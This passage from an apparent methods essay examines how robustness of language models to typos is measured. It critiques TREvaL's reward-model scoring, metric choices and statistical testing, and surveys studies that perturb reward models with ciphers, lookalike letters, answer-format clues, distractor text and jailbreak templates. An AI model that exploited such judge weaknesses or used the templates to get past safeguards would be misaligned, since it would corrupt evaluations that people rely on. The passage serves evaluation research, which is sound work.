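R(x′, y′) − R(x, y) = [R(x, y′) − R(x, y)] + [R(x′, y′) − R(x, y′)]

The left bracket measures the effect of changing the answer. The judge reads the clean prompt both times, so c(x) cancels, leaving the kind of difference that preference training determines. The right bracket measures how the judge's score changes when the answer stays the same and only the prompt changes. It contains c(x′) − c(x), which training on same-prompt pairs does not determine.

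Suppose the answer to the clean prompt scores 2.0. The answer to the garbled prompt is just as good and also scores 2.0 when the judge reads it with the clean prompt, but it scores 0.5 when the judge reads it with the garbled one. TREvaL would count this as a 1.5-point drop in the evaluated model's performance, although the whole drop came from the judge. Conversely, if the second answer is 1.5 points worse but the judge scores answers 1.5 points higher when it reads the garbled prompt, TREvaL would record no drop.

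Two of the Veronica answers show why the split would be useful. The version with "that" in place of "of" got almost the same answer as the clean question, yet lost about a quarter of the reward. The version with a colon there got an answer that wrongly called Veronica a variant of Virginia, yet scored 42.4, slightly above the clean question's 42.3. So an ungrammatical prompt doesn't always lower the score. Perhaps "that" lowered the score more than the colon did, or perhaps the judge rewarded the longer answer. Scoring both answers paired with the clean question would help distinguish these explanations.

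There are four possible scores for each question:

| | Judge reads the clean prompt | Judge reads the perturbed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean answer** | R(x, y) | R(x′, y) |
| **Perturbed answer** | R(x, y′) | R(x′, y′) |

The rows differ only in the answer and the columns only in the prompt. TREvaL compares the top-left score with the bottom-right one, so both the answer and the prompt change. Wang and colleagues print only one score per answer, so nobody can work out from their published examples how much of the difference comes from each.

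The right-hand column gives a second estimate of the damage, R(x′, y′) − R(x′, y), which is also free of the offset. The two estimates can differ. For example, a reply that asks what the user meant makes more sense after an unreadable question than after a clear one, so its score should drop less in the right-hand column. If the two columns show similar drops across many questions, it hardly matters which prompt the judge reads.

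Filling in the bottom-left cell for all seven models would have taken about 63,000 extra scores, and filling in the top-right cell would have taken about 63,000 more. Scoring an answer is much quicker than writing one, since the reward model processes the text only once. The experiment had already generated all its answers, so adding these scores would have taken relatively little computation.

### The case for each prompt

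The clean prompt is the better default because it records what the user wanted to know. An answer about a Serbian village doesn't help someone who asked about the name Veronica. Using the clean prompt also keeps typos out of the judge's input. Reward models may themselves react to typos, a possibility that Wu and colleagues and others have tested.

A judge that is shown the garbled text may also misread the question in the same way as the evaluated model. If both take "vejonica" for a place name, the judge can give the answer about the village a high score. This is a particular worry for TREvaL because its judge is closely related to the Beaver chat model.

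The argument for showing the judge the perturbed prompt is that the evaluated model was asked that prompt. When a swap produced "veronica the is meaning of what in english?", Beaver explained the word "what", which is a fair reading of those words but makes no sense as an answer to the clean question. A model shouldn't get a lower score for failing to guess information that only the judge had.

That objection is much stronger for heavy perturbations than for light ones. A good model can recover the meaning of a readable question with one or two typos, and the test is supposed to find models that fail to do so. If an alteration changes the question's meaning, the measurement is invalid whichever prompt the judge reads, and the researchers should drop the example.

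Outside experiments, the prompt the user typed is often the only one available to the judge. A company scoring its chatbot's replies to real users could have another model correct the spelling first, but then the scores would also depend on the corrections.

### The rainbow bridge

Requests for clarification are the hardest replies to score, whichever prompt the judge reads. In Wang and colleagues' example, Llama2-chat-7B's answer to the clean rainbow bridge question scored 73. In the altered version, "rainbow bridge" became "ttramminbow brnidge" and the other words were nearly as garbled. The model asked for the correct spelling, and that reply scored 35.

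The reply made a sensible request but then gave an irrelevant answer anyway, about how to cross a railway track safely. The judge may have marked the reply down for that answer. Because one score covers both parts, it doesn't show whether the judge penalizes a model for asking.

Wang and colleagues also ran both questions inside the chat template, or wrapper:

| | Clean question | Garbled question | Fall in score |
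|---|---|---|---|
| Without the wrapper | 73 | 35 | 38 |
| With the wrapper | 52.3 | 15.8 | 36.5 |

The wrapper lowered the scores for both clean and altered prompts by about 20 points, so the difference between them barely changed. This is consistent with the wrapped format subtracting a fixed amount from every score. As a percentage of the clean score, however, the drop from clean to altered is 52% without the wrapper and 70% with it.

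This may be a coincidence, because it comes from one question and the answers changed too. Both answers to the clean question begin with nearly the same sentences about pets, but the wrapped one goes on to credit the idea to a 1995 book by "Veterinarian Eckhart Tolle", who is a spiritual writer, not a vet. With the wrapper, the reply to the garbled question contained an apology, a request for clarification and then a made-up next message from the user. It's also odd that the wrapper would lower the scores, because PKU-Alignment uses the same wrapper in its example of how to run the reward model.

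Neither request for clarification scored well, even though the judge was apparently given the garbled question both times. So the main advantage of giving the judge the perturbed prompt, that it can then reward requests for clarification, may be small with this reward model. The same replies might have scored even lower with the clean question, but nobody has published those scores.

When the typos are light, researchers should base the main result on scores from a judge that reads the clean prompt, then rescore with the garbled prompt to check the judge. When the damage is heavier, they would do better to separate out requests for clarification before scoring and count them. Asking what "ttramminbow brnidge" means is more useful than explaining railway crossings, but a single reward score may not reflect that.

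## Turning reward scores into a robustness figure

A robustness experiment produces thousands of reward scores, which researchers have to condense into one number per model. The choice of number can greatly change how models rank. Among the seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, the same scores put Llama-7B sixth by drop rate but first by points of reward lost.

### Four summaries of the same scores

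Suppose a model answers six prompts, once in their clean form and once with typos, and a reward model scores all twelve answers next to the clean prompts. These scores are invented:

| Prompt | Clean answer | Perturbed answer | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
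| Mean | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The drop rate is the fall in the mean divided by the clean mean, or 0.9 / 1.5 = 60%.

The mean paired difference is the average of the last column, 0.9 points. It always equals the difference between the two means, but the individual differences also show how much the drop in score varies from prompt to prompt.

The probability that the clean answer wins is the share of prompts on which it scores higher, with ties counting as half. Here it wins on five of the six prompts, or 83%. If typos had no effect, this figure would be about 50%.

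The standardised effect size, the paired version of Cohen's d, is the mean paired difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The mean difference is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.86, so the effect size is about 1.05.

Preference training leaves the overall level of the scores arbitrary, so adding the same constant to every score shouldn't change a useful summary. The next table shows all four summaries after each of three changes to the scale.

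| | Original scores | 10 added | 2 subtracted | All doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop rate | 60% | 7.8% | −180% | 60% |
| Mean paired difference | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Clean answer wins | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Effect size | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The drop rate stays the same when all the scores are rescaled but changes when they are shifted. Subtracting 2 from every score, for example, makes the clean mean negative, and typos then appear to have greatly improved the answers. The mean paired difference is unaffected by a shift but doubles when the scores double. Neither change affects the other two measures.

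The last three summaries are also unaffected by an offset in the reward scores that varies from prompt to prompt, as long as the reward model scores both answers with the same prompt. TREvaL scores the two answers with different prompts, so any difference between the two offsets affects all four summaries.

Unlike the effect size, the win probability also stays the same when a judge stretches the scale unevenly, for example by spreading out high scores and squeezing low ones together, because it depends only on which answer scores higher.

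Another version of the win probability puts each difference through the Bradley–Terry formula and averages the results. For the six prompts this gives 69%, the share of comparisons in which people should prefer the clean answer, if the judge predicts their preferences correctly. This is easier to interpret than points of reward, but calculating it requires scores on the judge's original scale. Beaver lost 4.7 points on TREvaL's scale of 0 to 100, and putting 4.7 into the formula gives 99%, which is meaningless because Wang and colleagues had already rescaled the scores.

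Measures that are unaffected by changes of scale can still misrepresent how much a model's answers worsen. A model that gets very slightly worse on every prompt has a win probability of 100%, the same as a model whose answers all become far worse. If a model loses exactly 0.1 points on every prompt, the standard deviation of its losses is zero and its effect size is infinite, even though no user would notice the damage.

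With a single judge, the mean paired difference is probably the best main figure, because it measures how much quality fell and isn't affected by a constant offset in the judge's scores. The win probability and the effect size are safer for comparing results from different judges.

### Where the drop rate came from

The drop rate makes more sense on the kind of test it was designed for. *PromptRobust* (2023) introduced the formula as the performance drop rate, to compare the effect of adversarial prompts across 13 datasets. Models' clean scores vary widely between tests, so a fall of ten points can be serious on one and minor on another. Dividing the fall by the clean score makes results from different tests easier to compare.

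An accuracy of zero means the model gets nothing right, so a fall from 60% to 45% means it has lost a quarter of its correct answers. A fall in reward from 60 to 45 can be read as a loss of a quarter only if a reward of zero marks a worthless answer.

Even for accuracy, the formula treats gains and losses differently, as Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*. If a model's score on a question falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the drop rate is 87.5%, but if it rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the drop rate is −700%. A few large gains can therefore outweigh many losses in the average. The formula is also undefined when the clean score is zero and the perturbed score isn't, so researchers leave those questions out, which can bias the average.

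TREvaL avoids most of this by averaging the rewards first and dividing once. Dividing prompt by prompt would be worse for rewards than for accuracy, because rewards can be negative. On prompt 5 in the invented example, the score falls from −0.5 to −1.2, but the formula gives a drop of −140%, which looks like an improvement.

Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h instead, an effect size for the difference between two proportions:

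h = 2 arcsin √(perturbed score) − 2 arcsin √(clean score)

This effect size treats gains and losses alike and is defined for every pair of scores between 0 and 1. Reward scores can fall outside that range, and Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that another effect size may suit continuous scores better.

*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) still uses the drop rate, applying it to ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text. The division is reasonable there because overlap has a natural zero. The study then combines several measures, including the absolute value of the drop rate, into a single risk score. A model whose answers improve after perturbation therefore gets the same penalty as one whose answers get worse by the same percentage. This may be sensible for measuring consistency, but it doesn't measure lost quality.

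### TREvaL's results in points

Wang and colleagues report the average reward for each model under each of the nine perturbations, which is enough to calculate the mean loss in points. Calculating the effect size and the win probability would need the scores for individual questions. The first and last columns of figures below are calculated from those averages, and the middle one repeats the published drop rates.

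| Model | Mean loss in points | Published drop rate (%) | Drop rate with 50 added to every score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1.8 | 7.81 | 2.43 |
| Llama2-7B | 2.4 | 4.89 | 2.44 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.9 | 7.80 | 3.33 |
| Llama2-chat-70B | 3.2 | 5.02 | 2.81 |
| Llama2-chat-7B | 3.3 | 5.41 | 2.97 |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 3.9 | 6.26 | 3.43 |
| Beaver-7B | 4.7 | 10.98 | 5.09 |

(The published figure for Llama2-chat-13B contains a small slip. One of its nine entries is 1.6% where the printed rewards give 0.8%, so the average should be about 6.17%. The ranking stays the same.)

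Llama-7B lost the fewest points of any model, but its clean average was only 22.6, so each lost point adds a lot to its drop rate, which is the loss divided by the clean average. Llama2-chat-70B lost nearly twice as many points but has a much lower drop rate because its clean average was 63.6.

Adding 50 to every score leaves the answers unchanged but moves Llama-7B from sixth place to a practical tie for first with Llama2-7B. Adding only about 11 brings Llama-7B level with Llama2-chat-13B, and adding 28 brings it level with Llama2-chat-70B. As the added amount grows, the drop rates shrink and the ranking by drop rate approaches the ranking by drop in points.

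TREvaL's rescaling of scores to 0–100 may offer some protection. The usual method is to subtract the lowest score in the data and divide by the range. If Wang and colleagues did that, a constant added to all the raw scores would cancel out. But zero would then be the score of the worst answer in the experiment, so a single extremely bad answer could change every drop rate.

Beaver comes last in every column, and Llama2-7B comes first or second. The comparisons within each family also hold. In the first family, the loss rises from 1.8 points for the pretrained model to 2.9 after supervised fine-tuning and 4.7 after RLHF. In the second, it rises from 2.4 points for the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model to 3.3 for its chat version.

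The case that fine-tuning makes models more fragile looks stronger in points than in drop rates, which were almost the same for Llama-7B (7.81%) and Alpaca (7.80%). But the same pattern also has a more mundane explanation.

### Less to lose

A model that answers clean prompts poorly can't lose many points when the prompt gets worse. This floor effect could explain the entire fine-tuning trend in points, because fine-tuning raises the clean scores.

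Beaver's score on one question fell by 65 points when the prompt was heavily misspelled. Asked for five security management tools to overcome computer crime, Beaver gave a detailed list that scored 91.7. The misspelled version began "five toos of security anagent", and Beaver replied, "Nine hoops are used in a game of croquet," which scored 26.7. Llama-7B's answers to unaltered prompts averaged only 22.6, so a typical Llama-7B answer could not have lost 65 points.

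Tests with an answer key show a similar effect. Ackerman and colleagues gave seven models factual questions from the PopQA dataset, with changes such as typos, odd capitalisation and paraphrases. They measured how much each model's accuracy moved in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Flan-T5-XXL answered only 13% of the original questions correctly, yet its figure of 0.06 makes it look very robust. Mixtral answered 39% correctly, and its figure was 0.16, the highest of the seven.

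The pattern reverses on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. There Flan-UL2 was right 97% of the time and had the lowest figure, 0.04, while two models with accuracies of 81% and 84% had the highest, 0.11. Models that are nearly always wrong or nearly always right have little room to change. Better models therefore look more fragile on the hard test and more robust on the easy one, and neither result is strong evidence of how they handle typos.

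For rewards, one remedy is to measure the loss as a share of what the model had to lose:

share lost = (mean clean reward − mean perturbed reward) / (mean clean reward − floor)

This measure is the drop rate with rewards measured from a floor, the reward of a useless answer, instead of from an arbitrary zero. Adding a constant to every reward changes the ordinary drop rate but not this one, because the floor shifts by the same amount as the other scores.

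The result depends heavily on the choice of floor. The lowest reward that Wang and colleagues print for a Veronica answer is 13.9, given to a reply that only asked what "a picture is worth a thousand words" means. With that as the floor, Llama-7B becomes the least robust model, losing 20%, followed by Beaver at 16% and Alpaca at 12%. The Llama 2 models all lose between 6% and 8%.

The floor could also be 28, since Alpaca and Beaver both score about that with the heaviest misspellings. With that floor, both lose just over 31%, and the difference between them disappears. That would remove the experiment's best evidence that RLHF makes models less robust. Llama-7B's clean answers score below 28, so it can't be the floor for every model. But the judge may well score a fluent, irrelevant sentence higher than rambling text from a pretrained model, in which case each model has its own floor.

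Researchers could measure these floors instead of guessing them. They could pair each question with the same model's answer to another question chosen at random, and have the judge score the mismatched pair. The model wouldn't need to generate new answers, and the scores would show the reward for text that is as fluent as its usual output but useless to the person asking.

### Answering the same question twice

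Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers to the same clean prompt can differ in quality. The size of this difference is called the noise floor, and any loss in quality from typos has to be distinguishable from it. To measure the noise floor, researchers have the model answer the clean prompt twice, score both answers against that prompt, and compare the scores as if one answer had come from a perturbed prompt.

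Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) base their method in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* on this comparison. They collect several answers to the original prompt and several to the altered one, then measure how similar the original answers are to each other and to the new ones. If the two sets of similarities look alike, the alteration had no detectable effect.

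One experiment added "Act as" and a role before a medical question. GPT-4's answers shifted by 0.22 for "doctor" and 0.20 for "nurse", neither statistically significant, and by 0.32 for "comedian", which was significant. A figure of 0.2 here is therefore roughly what chance produces. Without the comparison to chance, someone could easily have reported that GPT-4 changes its medical answers when told to act as a nurse.

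This method detects changes in meaning, but a changed answer can be just as good. To measure robustness as preserved quality, one would have to replace the similarities with reward scores.

Noise affects some summaries more than others. In a mean paired difference, chance differences between answers tend to cancel, so the mean over many clean–clean pairs is close to zero. Noise only affects how far from zero it might be. A summary that ignores the sign, such as the average size of the change, stays above zero even if typos have no effect, because the chance differences can't cancel.

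TREvaL has no second set of clean answers, but some of its results can stand in for one. Level 1 swaps and synonyms barely alter the questions and leave many short ones unchanged. Across the seven models, they give 14 average losses, 11 of them within 0.4 points of zero. Three of the losses are negative, each an apparent gain of 0.2 points, which chance could easily produce. If the difference in score between two answers to the same question had a standard deviation of 6 points, the average over 1,000 questions would have a standard error of 6 / √1000, or about 0.2.

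By that standard, Llama2-chat-70B and Llama2-chat-7B are tied, with losses of 3.2 and 3.3 points. Beaver's loss of 4.7 and Alpaca's of 2.9 clearly differ, whatever the reason. Beaver's loss of 0.9 from level 1 swaps also looks too large to be noise alone, though most of its questions may have been long enough for the program to alter.

More answers per prompt would reduce the noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only prediction noise, but that was usually the larger of the two across many tests and pairs of models.

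Sida Wang also recommends comparing scores question by question, because a hard question tends to be hard for both sides of the comparison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between a typical pair of models has to be about 11 percentage points to be significant if the analysis ignores the pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. In the invented six-prompt example, the standard error of the 0.9-point loss is 0.66 if you treat the clean and perturbed scores as unrelated groups, and 0.35 if you use the paired differences.

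Researchers can also reduce noise by giving both runs the same random numbers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) tried this on questions from a chatbot comparison site, with GPT-4o picking the better answer. Models generally beat each other less often when they shared random numbers, so ties must have become more common. The change was significant when the models were similar, and a robustness test compares a model with itself, for example on prompts with and without typos. A reported win probability is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state how they handled randomness and ties.

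### Questions chosen for their long answers

TREvaL uses the 1,000 questions, out of 5,600, to which Beaver gave the longest answers. This selection is a second reason Beaver's reward could fall even if typos had no effect.

An answer can be long because the question needs one or because the model happened to write more that time. Selecting the longest answers selects for both. If the model answers the same questions again, the new answers will be shorter on average, because the extra length that came from chance usually won't recur. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

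The effect can be large for length. Suppose lengths follow a bell curve and half of their variance is luck. The longest 1,000 of 5,600 answers would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, but fresh answers to the same questions would average only about 0.7. If the judge gives longer answers higher scores, the reward would fall too.

This matters only if Wang and colleagues reused the answers from the selection step as Beaver's clean answers. Beaver's clean score would then be inflated, while those of the other six models would not, because they played no part in the selection. This would make Beaver look less robust, which matches the experiment's result.

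The published figures suggest that the effect is small, though. An inflated clean score would add the same amount to all nine of Beaver's losses. The smallest loss, for level 1 synonyms, is 0.3 points, so the inflation is probably no more than that, allowing for noise, whereas Beaver lost 1.8 points more than Alpaca on average. This reasoning fails if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because questions that level 1 left unchanged would then get the same long answers that scored well by chance.

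Researchers can easily avoid the problem by selecting questions with one set of answers and scoring a different set, or by selecting the questions with a model that isn't in the comparison.

### A sign-flip test on six prompts

A permutation test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a loss as large as the one observed. The paired version flips the signs of the score differences, and six prompts are few enough to try every combination of signs.

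The test starts by assuming that typos have no effect. The clean and perturbed answers to a prompt are then two draws from the same source, and either was equally likely to score higher. The difference of 0.9 on prompt 1 could just as well have been −0.9. The same is true of the differences on the other five prompts, so there are 2⁶ = 64 equally likely combinations of signs.

The observed differences are 0.9, −0.3, 2.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.6, with a mean of 0.9. Two of the 64 sign combinations have a mean at least that high. They are the observed one and the one that makes all six differences positive, which has a mean of 1.0. The next highest mean is 0.87, from making only the 0.4 negative. The p-value is therefore 2/64, or about 0.03.

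If typos had no effect, a loss this large would therefore occur about 3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold. The test is one-sided because it checks only whether the answers got worse. Also counting equally large improvements would double the p-value to about 0.06.

With 1,000 prompts there are far too many combinations to list, so the program tries a random sample of them. If it tries B combinations and c of them have a mean at least as high as the observed one, the p-value is

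p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

The added 1s count the observed result as one of the combinations, which prevents a p-value of exactly zero. Rauba and colleagues use the same formula, but they shuffle whole answers between two groups instead of flipping signs. *Reward Auditor* applies a sign-flip test to reward models themselves.

The test doesn't require the differences to be normally distributed, but the reward model must score both answers against the same prompt. Otherwise, the effect of typos on its scoring could produce a significant result.

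The prompts also have to be independent. TREvaL compares nine altered versions of each question with the same clean answer. If that answer was unusually good, all nine differences will be too large. Treating all 9,000 differences as separate evidence would make the result look far more certain than it is. For an overall test, it is better to average the nine differences for each question first, then flip the sign of the average.

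### Testing many perturbations

Testing each kind and level of perturbation separately also makes false alarms more likely. With a threshold of 5%, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the perturbation has no effect, so nine independent tests have a 37% chance of at least one. Covering all seven models would take 63 tests, and about three would look significant by chance even if no perturbation had an effect.

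The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For nine tests, each p-value must be below 0.05 / 9, or about 0.0056. The six-prompt example no longer passes, and no set of six prompts could, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/64, or 0.016. A test needs at least eight prompts to pass. For 63 tests, the threshold is about 0.0008, so the program also needs to try more than 1,250 combinations of signs to get a p-value that low.

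Rauba and colleagues suggest Bonferroni as the default and note that larger samples can make up for its stricter threshold. Bonferroni is rather strict when researchers expect most perturbations to do some damage and want to know which ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant, rather than the chance of any false alarm.

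With nine tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/9, the second with 0.05 × 2/9, and so on. The last p-value at or below its threshold is significant, as are all smaller ones. For example, the p-values might be 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.03, 0.04, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The fourth, 0.019, is below its threshold of 0.022. The fifth, 0.03, is above its threshold of 0.028, and the rest also exceed theirs, so four perturbations count as harmful. Only the first two would be significant with a Bonferroni correction, and six would be with no correction.

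A statistically significant loss can still be too small to matter. With 1,000 prompts, a loss of half a point on TREvaL's scale could easily be significant if the noise is as low as the level 1 results suggest, but few users would notice it. Researchers should decide before the experiment how large a loss they would tolerate, then check whether the mean paired difference exceeds that limit by more than the margin of error. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a model is robust, since a test on six prompts with noisy scores would fail to detect quite serious damage.

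## How reward models react to reworded and misspelled text

Even a statistically significant loss of reward can come from the reward model, since it is also a language model and typos can disturb it. Researchers test for this by altering the text of preference pairs and checking whether the reward model still scores the better answer higher, which it often doesn't. But most of these tests alter the answers as well as the prompt, whereas a robustness test puts typos only in the prompt, so their headline figures don't apply directly to robustness tests. They also miss one kind of error that matters a great deal for TREvaL.

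### Ranking, confidence and level

Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to the better of two answers and 0.5 to the worse one. Someone then adds typos to the prompt, leaves both answers alone and scores them again. The last two rows of this table show two invented outcomes:

| | Better answer | Worse answer | Judge's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 2.0 | 0.5 | 82% |
| Typos narrow the gap | 1.2 | 0.9 | 57% |
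| Typos lower both scores | −1.0 | −2.5 | 82% |

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which a judge scores the better answer higher. It stays the same here because the better answer scores higher in every row. The judge's confidence is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the better answer. It drops to 57% when the gap between the two scores narrows, so it reflects damage that ranking accuracy does not.

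If typos lower both answers' scores by 3 points, neither measure changes, but TREvaL would count the better answer's entire drop as damage to the evaluated model's answer.

Published tests of reward models mostly measure ranking or confidence, so a reward model could pass all of them and still be a poor judge for TREvaL.

### Translated prompts and translated answers

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested one reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on an older language model called DeBERTa. They gave it pairs of English summaries that people had compared, with the text to be summarised as the prompt. They then altered prompts and answers separately and together by translating the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

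The researchers measured both accuracy and calibration error. A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so when it is 80% confident in its choices, it ranks about 80 of 100 pairs correctly. To calculate the error, they sorted the pairs into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, giving larger groups more weight.

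| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.53 |
| Translated | English | 70.29 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.69 | 20.03 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44 | 19.8 |

Translating the prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy by 2.0 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6. Calibration error fell with translated prompts but rose with translated summaries, so the model's confidence in judging those summaries didn't fall enough to match its lower accuracy.

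Translation isn't much like a typo, so LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Changing the summaries again did more harm than changing the prompts. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected.

This is partly a bad sign, because a reward model that can choose the better summary without a readable prompt must be judging largely by the summaries themselves. That works well enough when both summaries describe the same text and differ mainly in writing quality. But in a robustness test, answers often fail because they are off topic. Beaver's description of the Serbian village, for example, was fluent, and a reward model could tell it was useless only by comparing it with the question.

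The same experiment contains some evidence about the level of the scores. LeVine and colleagues wanted to detect unfamiliar text from the scores alone, so they calculated an "energy" for each pair:

energy = −log(e^R(x, y₁) + e^R(x, y₂))

If both scores fall by 3 points, the energy rises by exactly 3, so it detects shifts in both scores that ranking and confidence can't. They reported how well the energy separates altered pairs from unaltered ones as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered pair has a higher energy than a randomly chosen unaltered one. The AUROC would be 50% if the alteration had no effect on the energy.

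The figure was 63% for translated prompts with the original summaries, 73% for translated summaries and 77% for both. So the scores tended to be lower when the prompt was in another language, even with the same summaries. A change in the gap between the two scores can also change the energy, but accuracy hardly changed with translated prompts, so a shift in their overall level is the more likely cause.

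This result comes from one small reward model and a drastic change to the prompt, but it shows that the right-hand bracket in the earlier split, R(x′, y′) − R(x, y′), can matter in practice.

### Typos, paraphrases and lookalike letters

Wu and colleagues tested newer judges on a much wider range of alterations. They built reWordBench by altering the preference pairs in RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models, in 28 ways. They then tested ten reward models on it that were near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven were scalar and three were generative, and they had from 3 to 70 billion parameters.

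The alterations include typos, paraphrases, stray quotation marks, meaningless phrases and changes aimed at particular subjects such as programming. Most typo versions change one letter in 30% of the words, and another swaps neighbouring letters in half of them. These rates are high but within the range that Zhao and colleagues used. Llama 3 70B wrote the paraphrases, with instructions to keep the meaning completely the same. Both the typos and the paraphrases alter the prompt and the two answers.

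The appendix gives results for each model. Here are seven of the ten, with the fall in ranking accuracy in percentage points:

| Reward model | Original accuracy (%) | Paraphrase | Keyboard typos | Inserted letters | One word deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 90 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 91 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 85 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
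| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 75 | 10 | −6 | −5 | −1 |
| InternLM2-20B | 88 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 83 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 4 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B (generative) | 92 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Keyboard typos, which replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, lowered scores by an average of 4.7 points across all ten models. Paraphrasing lowered scores more than keyboard typos did for six of the seven models in the table. This seems surprising, because a person would find the paraphrase much easier to read.

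The paraphrases may have changed the quality of the answers as well as the wording. If an answer was worse because of clumsy writing, a capable language model could fix that by rewriting it, and a change in the reward model's ranking would then not be an error. Wu and colleagues checked a small number of altered texts by hand and found them reasonable, but they acknowledge that the meaning isn't guaranteed to stay the same. The typo results are easier to interpret because random typos are unlikely to turn the worse answer into the better one.

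A reward model's size doesn't seem to protect it from typos. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 83% to 66% with keyboard typos, the largest drop of the ten models, while URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B barely changed. QRM-Llama3.1-8B improved from 75% to 81%, so its scores depend on more than the meaning of the text. Perhaps the typos disrupted some surface feature of the clean text that had been misleading it.

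Another alteration replaces letters with lookalikes, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin one. The text looks the same to a person, but the computer stores different characters. InternLM2-20B's accuracy fell from 88% to 53%, where guessing would give 50%, and the 70-billion-parameter Skywork critic's fell from 92% to 59%. Few users type lookalike letters, though they turn up in text that software has extracted from scanned pages. Anyone who includes them in a robustness test should remove them from the text the reward model scores.

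### A clue in the answer format

The maths problems in RewardBench contain an accidental clue to which solution is correct. The correct solution always gives its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command, and the wrong one always gives it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model dropped from above 95% to 73%. The scores of the correct solutions fell and those of the wrong ones rose.

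Most of the reward models other than InternLM2-20B lost between 5 and 20 points, so their high scores on the original test depended partly on the presence of a box. InternLM2-20B was unaffected, so a reward model doesn't have to depend on this clue.

The maths format hardly matters for a test with typos, but typos can easily change the format of an answer in other ways. For example, the evaluated model may answer the clean prompt with a bulleted list and the garbled one with a short paragraph. A judge that has learned to associate lists with good answers will then score the paragraph lower, even if it contains the same information.

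The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 alterations. Choosing a judge from the top of a leaderboard is therefore risky if the judge will read altered text.

Wu and colleagues also examined the raw scores and found that some alterations changed them drastically while leaving most rankings intact. They describe the loss of ranking accuracy as a lower bound on the effect of these weaknesses, mainly because unstable scores could disrupt training. Ranking accuracy is also less relevant than score stability to a robustness test like TREvaL, which uses the scores and does no ranking.

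### Prompts the judge can't read

Only eight of the 28 alterations change the prompt and leave both answers unchanged. Two encode the prompt in a simple cipher, two add distracting text, and four put the prompt inside a template designed to trick chatbots into answering harmful requests. None of the eight adds typos to the prompt or paraphrases it.

The ciphers are the most like very heavy misspelling. One of them, Rot-13, shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "ocean" becomes "bprna". It is common online, and many language models can decode it to some extent. The prompt also explains the cipher and gives an example.

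Six of the seven scalar models still picked the better answer between 60% and 68% of the time. The three generative models managed 77% to 86%, perhaps because they decoded some of the question. A shift of two places, which is much rarer online, lowered most of the figures a little further. (The printed explanation of this second cipher wrongly says that it shifts letters by 13 places, which can't have helped.)

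GRM-Llama3-8B was the exception. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 28% with Rot-13 and to 19% with the two-place shift. In both cases it consistently scored the worse answer higher, and it isn't clear why.

Even without a readable question, a scalar judge still tends to choose the better answer about two times out of three, probably from the answer's general appearance. This fits what LeVine and colleagues found with random prompts. When TREvaL's judge scores an answer paired with "wuhitatf isop the cmemaningc komf veruonicla ipn english?", it may likewise reward fluent text and give little weight to whether the text is about Veronica.

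The distracting text was a copy of the better answer, placed before or after the question with an instruction to ignore it. When it came before the question, accuracy fell by 3 to 43 points. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B fell the most, from 87% to 44%, although it was one of the models least affected by typos. A reward model that withstands one kind of alteration can therefore be very sensitive to another, so researchers need to test it on the kind they plan to use.

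The safety templates had even more varied effects. When a prompt asks for something harmful, the judge should prefer a refusal with or without a template. Some reward models preferred refusals slightly more often with a template, but one template reduced a generative model's accuracy from 91% to 8%.

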